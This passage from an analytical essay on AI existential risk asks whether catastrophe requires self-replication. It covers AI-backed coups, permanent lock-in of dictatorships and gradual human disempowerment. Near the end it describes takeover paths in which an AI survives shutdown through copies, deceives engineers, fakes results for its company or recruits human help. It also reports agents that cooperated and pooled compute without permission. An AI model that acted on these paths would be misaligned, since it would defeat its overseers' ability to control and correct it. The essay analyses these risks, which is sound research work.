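All these routes assume very capable AI. Its abilities might level off before it could replace an army or outmanoeuvre a government, and AI research might not speed up enough to give anyone a decisive lead. Today's politicians, generals, judges and rival companies would also resist, because they all stand to lose if a small group takes over. Coups in mature democracies are extremely rare.

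A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would make it easy for misaligned AI to take power itself, because the plotters would have to rely on AI while weakening the humans who could restrain it. Fear of this might deter a cautious plotter, but if a human coup went ahead and failed, the result could be an AI takeover instead of a return to democracy.

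Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentrated power leads to permanent disempowerment only if it becomes harmful and the available means of correcting it fail. People have removed many dictators, so the case that a successful seizure of power would be an existential catastrophe depends on showing why they couldn't remove this group.

### How dictatorships have ended

Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) examines the governments that tried to control every part of life in 20th-century Russia, Germany, China and elsewhere, and asks whether such a government could last for a very long time. Those governments killed more than 100 million civilians. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan observed that the main totalitarian regimes had been fairly short-lived and asked whether this was inherent or accidental. If it was accidental, future rulers might learn from their predecessors'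 mistakes.

Caplan argued that how long a totalitarian state lasts depends mainly on succession. A founder has to find heirs who still believe in the system. But while free countries exist, the state has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or risk falling behind its rivals, and those ideas may weaken the leaders' belief in the system. He concluded that the greatest technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem, and the greatest political danger was movement towards a world government.

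*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes three outcomes when an autocratic leader loses power: elected leaders take over, someone from the same ruling group takes over, or a different group establishes a new autocracy. Since the Second World War, most breakdowns of autocratic regimes have not led to democracy.

A ruler's death usually changes even less. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other exits, including coups, civil wars and foreign intervention.

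Caplan was partly right about succession, because a regime can survive while its aims change. The Soviet Communist Party kept power after Stalin died but killed far fewer people. The Chinese Communist Party kept power after Mao died, and Deng Xiaoping then moved the economy towards markets. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan suggests that later dictators are generally milder because revolutions favour fanatics who will take enormous risks, while stable regimes attract cautious careerists. An AI system that preserved the founder's goals would prevent this improvement.

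An 87% survival rate is also less impressive over the long run. If a regime changed rulers every 20 years and had an 87% chance of surviving each change, its chance of surviving all 50 changes in a thousand years would be 0.87⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, even ignoring coups, wars and revolts.

*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites research that attributes about a third of all leaders' exits from autocracies to coups. But a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said that rulers with highly personal power are often vulnerable in their first years, before they have purged their rivals, while after 20 years they are more likely to die in office. An AI-backed ruler who survived the early struggle might therefore become much harder to remove.

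Dictators also ruin themselves through bad decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* theorizes that repression makes a ruler safer for now but makes the consequences of losing power later worse. The ruler then values loyalty over competence when choosing subordinates, and makes worse decisions as a result. Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union is one of the paper's examples. An AI adviser could in principle be both loyal and competent. But if the ruler trained it never to deliver bad news, it would withhold the same information that a frightened general would.

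| What has ended regimes | How AI could protect the ruler | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the ruler | An AI system keeps pursuing the ruler's goals | Its goals are wrong, or someone changes them |
| Coup | Machines replace officers who might defect | Insiders fight over who commands the machines |
| Popular revolt | Surveillance exposes organizers, and strikes lose their force | The regime still needs some human workers |
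| Defeat in war | A technological lead disarms or deters rivals | Rivals catch up, or already have nuclear weapons |
| Economic failure | AI does the work and gives competent advice | The ruler ignores or distorts the advice |

AI would probably do the most to remove the first three. Defeat in war would remain possible as long as powerful rivals existed, and a government with no rivals could survive a lot of economic failure.

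### How a regime could lock itself in

The most detailed argument that AI could make a regime permanent is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values exactly and to build institutions that pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim anyone is likely to do this.

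Constitutions and holy books preserve words for centuries, but people reinterpret the words. An AI system could also preserve the judgement behind them. A ruler could train a system to answer questions as the ruler would. Later officials, who might also be AI systems, could ask it what to do in a situation the ruler had never imagined, and it would give the same answer after a thousand years as on the first day.

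Digital storage makes this possible because a computer can detect and repair errors before they accumulate. In a simple scheme, the computer stores each digit three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored digit has an independent chance p of being wrong by the next check, the vote fails with probability

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. Lock-in may depend on copying if it uses stored backups, but people would make the backups deliberately, and they could sit unused in a vault.

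The institution must also act on the values it has stored. Its AI systems could compare their decisions with those of the preserved original, and the regime could reset any system that had drifted. Human officials grow old, make friends, lose faith and have ambitions for their children, whereas an AI official could start every day in the same state. AI systems in charge would also not die, so they would not need successors.

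Accurate storage doesn't help if an enemy destroys the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore assume that some group first gains enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger. That dominance would remove most of the dangers that have ended past regimes.

To be permanent, a regime would still have to be extremely stable. If it has the same 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. For it to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its annual risk would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 billion. No human institution has shown anything close to that reliability.

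But the risk doesn't have to start that low if it keeps falling. Let h(t) be the annual risk of collapse t years after the seizure. The chance that the regime never falls is

e^(−H), where H is the sum of h(t) over all future years

Suppose the risk is 1% a year in the first century, 0.5% in the second, 0.25% in the third, and so on. The centuries add 1, ½, ¼ and so on to H, which approaches 2, so the regime has about a 13% chance of lasting forever. Almost all the risk comes in the first few centuries, so a regime that survived them would be fairly safe, provided that the risk kept halving each century.

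The lock-in argument is essentially that AI would make the risk fall in this way. This is plausible for decay from within, since rulers could keep improving surveillance and error correction. It is harder to believe for surprises, because nobody can list every discovery, accident or natural disaster that might occur over a million years. Holden Karnofsky had relied on lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he admitted that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". The later report by Riedel and his colleagues filled part of that gap, but nobody can test its claims about such long periods.

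### Would rivals or insiders bring it down?

Foreign enemies destroyed several totalitarian regimes, and they might do so again. Caplan thought the risk of lasting totalitarianism depended heavily on whether such rivals remained. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, his estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall and rose to 25% if only one country remained.

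A defender of the lock-in argument can reply that rivals may not stay rivals for long. If two economies follow the same exponential curve and one is a year behind, the leader stays ahead by the same percentage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this percentage lead widens if the growth rate rises over time. Suppose the leader's size in year t is 1/(10 − t) and the follower's is 1/(11 − t).

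| Year | Leader's size compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times |
| 9 | 2 times |
| 9.9 | 11 times |

The follower is never more than a year behind, but by the end it cannot compete with the leader. The formula makes the leader's economy infinitely large in year 10, which is impossible, so the pattern could hold only for a limited time. The follower could also steal the leader's technology, form an alliance or threaten nuclear war before the gap became too wide. Rivals' chances of stopping a dictator would depend largely on how quickly the lead grew and how soon they understood what was happening.

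Rivalry between regimes doesn't guarantee freedom either. If several great powers became AI-run dictatorships, each might fear the others and still offer its own people no way out. If one fell, another could absorb it. Humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no single regime lasted forever, as long as each one that fell was replaced by another dictatorship.

Splits inside the ruling group look more dangerous to a new regime. Six conspirators might cooperate until they had won and then disagree about who should give the AI its orders. One of them could use the technology that had brought them to power to overthrow the other five. They might try to prevent this by requiring joint approval for important commands, or by having the AI enforce an agreement among them. But even if one member did overthrow the rest, the dictatorship might continue under a single ruler, who would no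 longer face a threat from partners.

The dictator would also have to worry about the AI's loyalty. If auditors often fail to find secret loyalties, he can't be sure that engineers didn't build one into the AI that protects his regime. Error correction wouldn't help, because it would preserve a hidden loyalty or a badly specified goal just as well as the right one. Either flaw could easily ruin the dictator's plan. Everyone else would benefit only if people could still regain control, and an AI pursuing a mistaken goal might be no easier to remove than one pursuing the dictator's.

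Finally, nobody could ever observe that a regime was permanent. Suppose we know only that a regime has lasted a thousand years, and we start by treating every constant annual risk of collapse as equally likely. The regime then has only about an even chance of lasting another thousand. A claim of permanence therefore has to explain why the regime can't fall. Many empires that people confidently described as eternal have fallen.

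This objection is fair, but it applies to any prediction about the distant future. We don't need to wait a million years to judge that an extinct species won't return, because we understand why it won't. We understand AI-run governments much less well, since none exists, so we should be much less confident that they would be permanent. The existential risk would remain, because we have to decide whether to prevent such a regime before we can have proof that it would last.

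80,000 Hours has tried to estimate the chance of this happening in roughly the next century. It gives a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone tries and a 5% chance that they succeed, which multiply to about 0.3%. Each number is a guess, and the last matters most, since raising it from 5% to 50% would bring the total to about 3%. The estimate is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to fight back, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason not to fight back.

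### Is a permanent dictatorship existential?

A dictatorship that left billions of people alive would not be existential in the sense of extinction, but it could be on definitions based on lost potential. Greaves's test, which compares the loss with the loss from extinction, shows how much then depends on the quality of life under the regime. Let s be the chance that the regime never ends, and let v be the value of a future under it, as a fraction of the value humanity could otherwise expect. For simplicity, assume that extinction leaves no value and that if the regime does end, humanity recovers completely. The dictatorship is then existential if

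s(1 − v) > α

With s = 99% and v = 5%, the left side is 94%, which exceeds Greaves's suggested threshold of 90%. If the regime were kinder and v were 30%, the left side would be 69%, which exceeds a threshold of 50% but not one of 90%. If life under the regime were so bad that v was negative, the loss could be greater than from extinction.

Some dictatorships might allow a fairly good future. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could make even powerless people richer than today's billionaires, if their rulers chose to share. Someone might take power reluctantly, to stop a dangerous race to build AI, and then govern well. A ruler who could never lose power would have no practical need to censor critics or torture opponents.

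The last of these arguments is weaker than it looks. Caplan argued that totalitarian rulers needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and that most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A ruler with that ambition would still have it after every threat had gone. Good character isn't enough either, because a kind ruler can be badly mistaken. If well-meaning Romans had been able to lock in their values, slavery might have been permanent. A generous dictator could reduce this danger by leaving future generations free to change course, but more freedom would make the dictatorship less permanent.

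People will also disagree about v. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and happiness might give a rich, peaceful dictatorship a high score, while someone who values self-government for its own sake would give it a much lower one. *Democratising Risk* objects to defining existential risk by lost value because the definition ties the field to a particular group's values. Using permanent disempowerment as the endpoint avoids part of this problem, because even a comfortable population would count as permanently disempowered if it had no chance of regaining influence.

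On that definition, an AI-backed dictatorship is a stronger counterexample than nuclear war to the claim that existential catastrophe requires replication. The regime itself would make the catastrophe last, by watching for opponents and stopping them. The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that one group could overcome every rival before the rivals obtained similar AI. A dictatorship confined to one country could be terrible for its people and last for centuries, but humanity's future would still be open elsewhere.

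## Could humanity lose control gradually, with no AI copying itself?

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Companies might replace their workers with AI because their competitors are doing so, and governments might replace officials and soldiers for the same reason. Each decision might make sense to the people making it, but together the decisions could leave almost everyone without influence in every country at once, which would be hard for a dictator to achieve.

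Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think the process could end in an existential catastrophe even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system sets out to take power. Their argument doesn't require an AI system to copy itself, but it does assume that people run AI on a huge scale.

### Why institutions serve people

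Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and governments give people what they want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

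Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose the income that gives companies a reason to make what those people want. A company that kept humans in charge would lose business to competitors that didn't. The process might start before AI could do the work, because students would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, giving employers another reason to automate them. Wages might also be a misleading guide to how far this has gone, because in one simplified projection they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

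Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs needed human minds to spread. Many harmful ideas spread, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produced and selected most of what people read and watched, an idea could keep spreading even while it ruined the people who believed it.

Elected governments, like dictators, have needed their citizens' cooperation. Rulers who wanted productive workers and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Judges and officials could also use discretion when applying the law. AI could replace people in all these roles, and AI-written laws might become too complex for people to understand without AI.

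A healthy institution may be unable to rescue a failing one. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion in favour of more automation. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that people answer each part of the argument by pointing to another institution, without noticing that the same loss of dependence on humans weakens all of them.

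A simple calculation shows why these connections matter. Score human influence over society at 100, and suppose automation directly removes 10 points. Suppose also that every point lost leads to k further points lost, because people have less money to campaign with or less power to strike. The total loss is

10 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 10/(1 − k)

If k is 0.5, people lose 20 points. If it is 0.8, they lose 50, and if it is 0.9 or more, they eventually lose everything. Nobody has measured k, but Kulveit and colleagues in effect argue that it is high.

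Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of a single abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that may not be catastrophic individually but together weaken society until even a modest trigger could cause an irreversible collapse.

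### A state that stops needing its workers

Imagine a state that raises $100 billion a year, half of it from wage taxes. Over the next few decades, AI replaces most workers and the economy grows. The state now raises $400 billion a year, most of it from AI companies and only a twentieth from wage taxes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| Taxes on wages | $50 billion (50%) | $20 billion (5%) |
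| Loss if a general strike halves taxable wages for a year | $25 billion (25% of revenue) | $10 billion (2.5% of revenue) |
| Result of spending $4 billion a year on training that raises wages by 10% | $1 billion gain | $2 billion loss |

A government that cancelled an election would once have risked losing a quarter of its revenue to a strike, compared with a fortieth now. The real difference would probably be larger, because the earlier strike would also have closed the businesses that paid the other taxes, whereas machines would keep working through a strike now.

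Training workers used to pay for itself and now loses money, but the state can afford it more easily than before because the $4 billion cost is now 1% of its budget, down from 4%. Its citizens might well enjoy better services than their parents did, but they would have less power to insist on them.

Citizens have leverage through their votes as well as their money. Politicians in democracies court pensioners, who pay little tax on wages, because they vote. Citizens' influence therefore wouldn't fall tenfold just because the wage share of revenue did. But it is uncertain whether a government would keep respecting votes if voters could no longer back them up with strikes, taxes or military service.

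The state could tax spending instead of wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that taxes on consumption might become the main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. But taxing human consumption could later be inadequate if autonomous AI systems produced most economic value and used a growing share of resources. Such a tax would also give citizens little leverage if the money they spent came from the government.

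States that live on oil income are the closest real comparison, and their citizens have fared very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout those years. Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that autocrats share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Norway's oil also made its people rich, but Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found any.

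*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, is therefore wrong to include Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. It argues more convincingly that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Norway's experience also suggests that good institutions need to come first.

The comparison with oil is too optimistic in some ways. The sultan of Oman needed human soldiers and had reason to fear a revolt. A government with AI-run police and drones might not need soldiers or fear a revolt. Oil workers and their families can also look for jobs abroad, but nobody could emigrate to find work if AI had replaced workers everywhere.

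### Could people own the AI, or have it represent them?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappear, the income goes to whoever owns the machines. By default the owners are people, who could have AI invest their money. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. People would then still have most of the money, and companies would still make what people wanted. On this view, a few people would probably become very powerful, which would be bad but would not disempower everyone.

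Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces property rights, so this solution relies more heavily on the state. A co-author added that people who lose their savings today can live on their wages, but people who depend entirely on investments could lose everything at once. Income can also belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue on behalf of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it.

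A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power subtly. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and executed one king, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. This is a good objection because it suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing power and fight back. But the example still shows that rulers can keep their titles long after losing the power that came with them.

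Davidson's other main objection is that people could have loyal AI. If everyone had an honest AI adviser, voters would understand what was happening and could demand a change. Advisers would also warn the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies, who are few enough to reach an agreement.

Kulveit answers that it matters whom the AI is loyal to. Companies and governments will build the most capable systems and train them to serve the institution. If a government's AI served the state as a whole, the president might end up signing whatever it drafted. If it served the president personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they stay rich and powerful for the rest of their lives and AI takes over afterwards. Every leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same.

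Davidson remains sceptical. He guesses that if developers could make AI reliably do what people want, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend). He also warns against assuming that delegating to AI is bad, because AI that was wiser than people and on their side might give them more control over their future.

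But when he tried to build the strongest version of the argument, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, people prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, and anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use systems that divert over 99% of what they produce to worthless ends. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, gave a much higher estimate, a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control and dies out as a result. The two estimates are so far apart that it would be unwise to rely on either.

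In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI, since developers can already copy good models cheaply, and he sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would conspire against humans. But Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a conspiracy, only that companies and governments follow their own incentives. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also questions how much control people have now. If institutions serve people less well today than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, remedies that rely on those institutions to correct themselves may not work.

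Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, but cheap models don't guarantee that profits will be spread widely. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the share of output that goes to AI owners because they can charge more than their costs. That share settles at about an eighth if their pricing power stays fixed, reaches about a quarter if it grows as automation advances, and approaches half if AI also captures a growing part of total output. These results depend on chosen assumptions and aren't forecasts, and the simulation leaves out competition between AI-run and human-run firms.

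Governments could share these profits with their citizens. In the model in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), the more of the profits a government captures, the less capable AI has to be before the government can afford a given payment to its citizens. But according to the paper, a concentrated market can also make governments dependent on a few suppliers, who might then be hard to tax.

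### Would people let it happen?

Another critic, Jedlička (2026), argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenarios in Kulveit and colleagues and in Kasirzadeh leave out most of what people would do. He objects that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so society slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. He identifies several missing steps.

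People would act on their beliefs about what was happening, whether or not those beliefs were true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of losing work to AI could transform politics long before AI could do most jobs.

They would also organize. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects displaced professionals to organize better than many earlier workers did. But people whose living depended on AI would organize too, and he thinks the two sides could come into serious and perhaps violent conflict.

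Early decisions about AI could lead societies to develop differently. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks with a law in 1846, and decisions about open models or safety rules might have similarly lasting effects. The European Union, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so Jedlička doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere or that disempowerment would be global.

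Finally, people would respond emotionally. Some would grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Others would feel that AI threatened their freedom and try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička combines these steps in the idea of a "social singularity", the point when people's expectations of advanced AI provoke reactions strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before AI reached the capabilities people feared, and might stop it from reaching them.

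In the earlier calculation, resistance would reduce k. If k is 0.8 but people win back 0.4 points for every point they lose, k falls to 0.4 and the total loss shrinks from 50 points to about 17. Jedlička is right that an argument for disempowerment has to account for resistance. A smooth, unopposed decline seems unlikely.

But he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. He accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and that humanity could still lose control for good. Some of his missing steps could make matters worse, since early decisions can be hard to undo and people attached to AI might fight to keep it. Differences between countries might not help much. Kulveit and colleagues point out that countries that limit AI could fall behind those that don't, which would concentrate power in the places where people have the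 least influence.

Resistance has the best chance while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. If people waited until their lives became visibly worse, they might already have lost most of their leverage.

### When would it be too late?

Handing decisions to AI is not in itself a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people may still keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

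Prosperity could hide how much of this control people were losing. Suppose the economy grows by 20% a year while the share of it that people control shrinks by 10% a year. People's income then grows by 8% a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). After 30 years they are ten times richer and control about 4% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Few voters would revolt over a falling share if their incomes doubled every nine years.

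By the time people wanted to reverse course, they might have forgotten how to manage without AI. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that as AI gets better at making decisions, people will leave more of them to it and so lose skills such as critical thinking. This would make reversing course slow and expensive but probably not impossible, because people could relearn the skills from books, or from AI itself, within a generation or two.

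Competition looks like the greater obstacle. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size, and one gives up most of its AI. If its economy then grows by 2% a year and its rival's by 10%, the rival's will be about four and a half times as large after 20 years. The country that cut back on AI might become too weak to defend its choice, so a lasting reversal could require most of the powerful countries to act together.

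The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how slow adoption can lead to a sudden failure. Traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms. Then US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded, all in less than half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control. But it is a poor precedent for a permanent loss, because the market recovered the same day and regulators could still investigate what had happened.

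Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and Kulveit and colleagues list it as an open question. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create and the complexity of new laws. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take back control. A country that relied heavily on AI but could manage without it would be safer than one that relied on it less but had no alternative.

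Testing possible ways of regaining control would provide better evidence. The three that Sienicki and Sienicki mention suggest practical tests, and the wage-tax example suggests a fourth.

| What people need to keep | Evidence that they still have it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The right to decide | Voters or officials overrule an AI system's advice, and policy changes | Elections change the government but not what it does |
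| A replacement | A ministry or bank can run for a week without its AI | No remaining staff could do the work or check it |
| Institutions that can change the rules | Countries agree on limits to AI and keep to them | Each country drops its limits when rivals don't follow |
| Leverage | The government would be in trouble if citizens stopped cooperating | Wage taxes, human soldiers and human officials all dwindle |

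One failed test wouldn't prove the loss was permanent, since people can retrain staff and rewrite laws. If all four kept failing in every major country, despite serious attempts to fix the problems, it would be much harder to see how people could regain control. But this evidence might arrive too late to be useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink so subtly that nobody would notice until AI had the authority. It suggests looking for trends over time, but says researchers must first define precisely what they are trying to detect.

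Existing measurements are at a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines when using AI models leaves people with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. Following an AI's advice doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. The study suggests that people working with AI might outcompete people working alone, so if AI distorted their judgement, important work could drift away from human values while humans still held the jobs. But a study of individual users can't show whether a whole society could change course.

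Extinction would require further steps. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-run industries might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many couldn't afford to live. Yet a few wealthy owners could keep humanity alive with a small part of their fortunes, so anyone arguing that extinction would follow must explain why none of them would do so. Permanent disempowerment is the more plausible outcome, and it could be an existential catastrophe even if people lived comfortably, as a permanent dictatorship could.

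If humanity lost control gradually, competition would multiply AI systems and spread them widely, because each company or government that adopted AI would give its rivals a reason to build or buy their own. Dependence on those systems would then make it hard to go back. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that going back would ever become impossible. A dictator would be determined to prevent any reversal, but here people might only need to agree on one while they still had enough power to carry it out.

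## Do these routes depend on copying after all?

A defender of the replication thesis can argue that these supposed counterexamples implicitly depend on copying. A dictator who replaced his soldiers with AI would need millions of instances of a model, and an economy in which companies used AI systems instead of hiring people would consist largely of such instances. Even the "one AI system" in control of a power grid might be thousands of processes running on different machines.

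The copies would also serve the same functions as a replicating pathogen. They would supply every office, barracks and control room with labour that nobody had to recruit or persuade. If someone destroyed an instance, the operator could start another from the same stored file. On this view, it was a mistake to call a permanent AI-backed dictatorship an exception to the thesis, because it is one of the best examples.

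### Strength in numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity by coming to rival it in numbers and resources. He addresses only whether they could succeed, not why they might try.

His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose a developer trains the first AI that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer. The developer can then use the same computers to run copies of it. The number of copies is

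N = C/(r × T)

where C is the number of calculations that training took, r is the number each copy needs per second, and T is how long the copies run, in seconds. Karnofsky took C as 10³⁰ and r as 10¹⁴, adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year.

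That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Copies that ran day and night would work more than four times as many hours as full-time workers. Karnofsky expects their number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. If it grew by half every year, it would pass 3 billion within six years.

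The estimate is sensitive to r. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing, the developer could run 3 million copies instead of 300 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes fewer but faster copies, writing that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million instances at 50 times human speed could do as much thinking as 50 million people, although they might spend much of their time waiting for slower machines.

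Numbers wouldn't be enough unless the copies cooperated, which Karnofsky assumes, and had computers that people couldn't switch off. He suggests they might persuade human allies to rent servers for them, or fake their results so that a company believed they were still working for it. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the number of copies a poor measure of what AI can do, because each copy needs computing power and energy, and useful work may also require local information, tools and permissions. Copies of one model may also share the same weaknesses.

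Karnofsky expects people to do most of the copying because it would be profitable. His argument therefore supports the defender's claim that the number of AIs matters, but not the claim that self-replication matters.

These routes may not require large numbers of copies. Karnofsky notes that the developer could instead run fewer copies of a larger model. He also describes Bostrom's older argument that a single system could become so much more intelligent than people that it could outplan them, hack computers worldwide and develop overpowering weapons. How much the four routes rely on copying therefore depends partly on whether one very capable instance could replace a million ordinary ones.

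METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately found one another during a security evaluation and acted together. OpenAI's researchers had launched them, along with tens of thousands of others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they pooled computing power from separate evaluations. The case is evidence that copies can cooperate without permission, but because people started these copies, it isn't evidence of self-replication.

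### Removing one kind of copying at a time

To find out how much each route depends on copying, we can remove one kind of copying at a time. Suppose first that no AI system can copy itself. Then suppose that nothing an AI releases can multiply either, which rules out contagious pathogens and computer worms. Finally, suppose that people can run only one instance of each AI model, and that it works no faster than a small team of experts. Without the limit on speed, a developer could replace a million copies with one much faster instance.

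A route still works without copying if it could reach the same endpoint. That doesn't make the route likely, since each one has weaknesses unrelated to copying.

| Route | No self-replication | No payload replication either | No copying by people either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Works: people have already built the warheads | Works, unless spreading fires count as replication: the soot itself doesn't multiply | Works: one false warning or one trusted adviser could help to start the war |
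| Control of infrastructure | **Disputed:** works if people hand over control, but an AI that seized it might need copies to survive a shutdown | **Disputed** for the same reason: outages and industrial gases don't multiply | **Disputed:** one instance could cause an outage but might not be able to stay in control |
| Entrenched power | Works: the rulers order the copies they need | Works: surveillance and weapons don't have to multiply | **Disputed:** probably fails, because the rulers would need human police and soldiers again |
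| Gradual disempowerment | Works: companies and governments choose to use AI | Works: nobody has to release anything harmful | Fails: there would be too few AI workers to replace people |

Nuclear war depends least on copying, although copying by people could still add to the danger. If two rival governments relied on the same model, for example, the same error might mislead both in a crisis. Removing payload replication weakens the case for extinction, however, because it rules out an epidemic among the survivors.

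The infrastructure route is harder to judge because the answer depends on how the AI gains control. If a government hands over control of its power grid, the AI does not need to copy itself. If the AI has to seize the grid, copies on other machines would be an obvious way to survive when engineers shut down the original. Without copies, it would have to deceive the engineers or make itself too useful to switch off.

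A single instance of the AI could send the command that blacks out a country, but it might not be able to stay in control. It would have to respond to every repair crew, and working at roughly human speed, it couldn't watch them all. Conventional automation might do some of this work. In the gas scenario, the AI would need control only until the factories had produced enough gas.

A dictatorship might need many copies of an AI to last, even if it began without them. A small group could use one AI adviser to plan a coup or find flaws in military computers. But if one instance could keep track of 1,000 people, watching 8 billion would take 8 million instances, and replacing soldiers or officials would take more. With a single instance, the rulers could still consult an AI that preserved the founder's judgement, but they would need human police, who could refuse to act on its answers.

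The rulers could avoid copying by training a separate model for every post, but this would take an absurd amount of computing. On Karnofsky's figures, training one model takes as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years. Once a regime had trained one model, it would need only about 0.03% more computing to run 100,000 copies as soldiers for a year. Training 100,000 different models would take 100,000 times as much computing as training one.

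The same arithmetic explains why gradual disempowerment fails the last test. Kulveit and colleagues list cheap copying among the reasons companies would prefer AI to people. A company can duplicate an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas each human expert needs years of training. If each model could fill only one job, most people would keep their jobs, and governments would still need them as taxpayers and soldiers. The defender is therefore right that this route depends on copying.

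### Does it matter who makes the copies?

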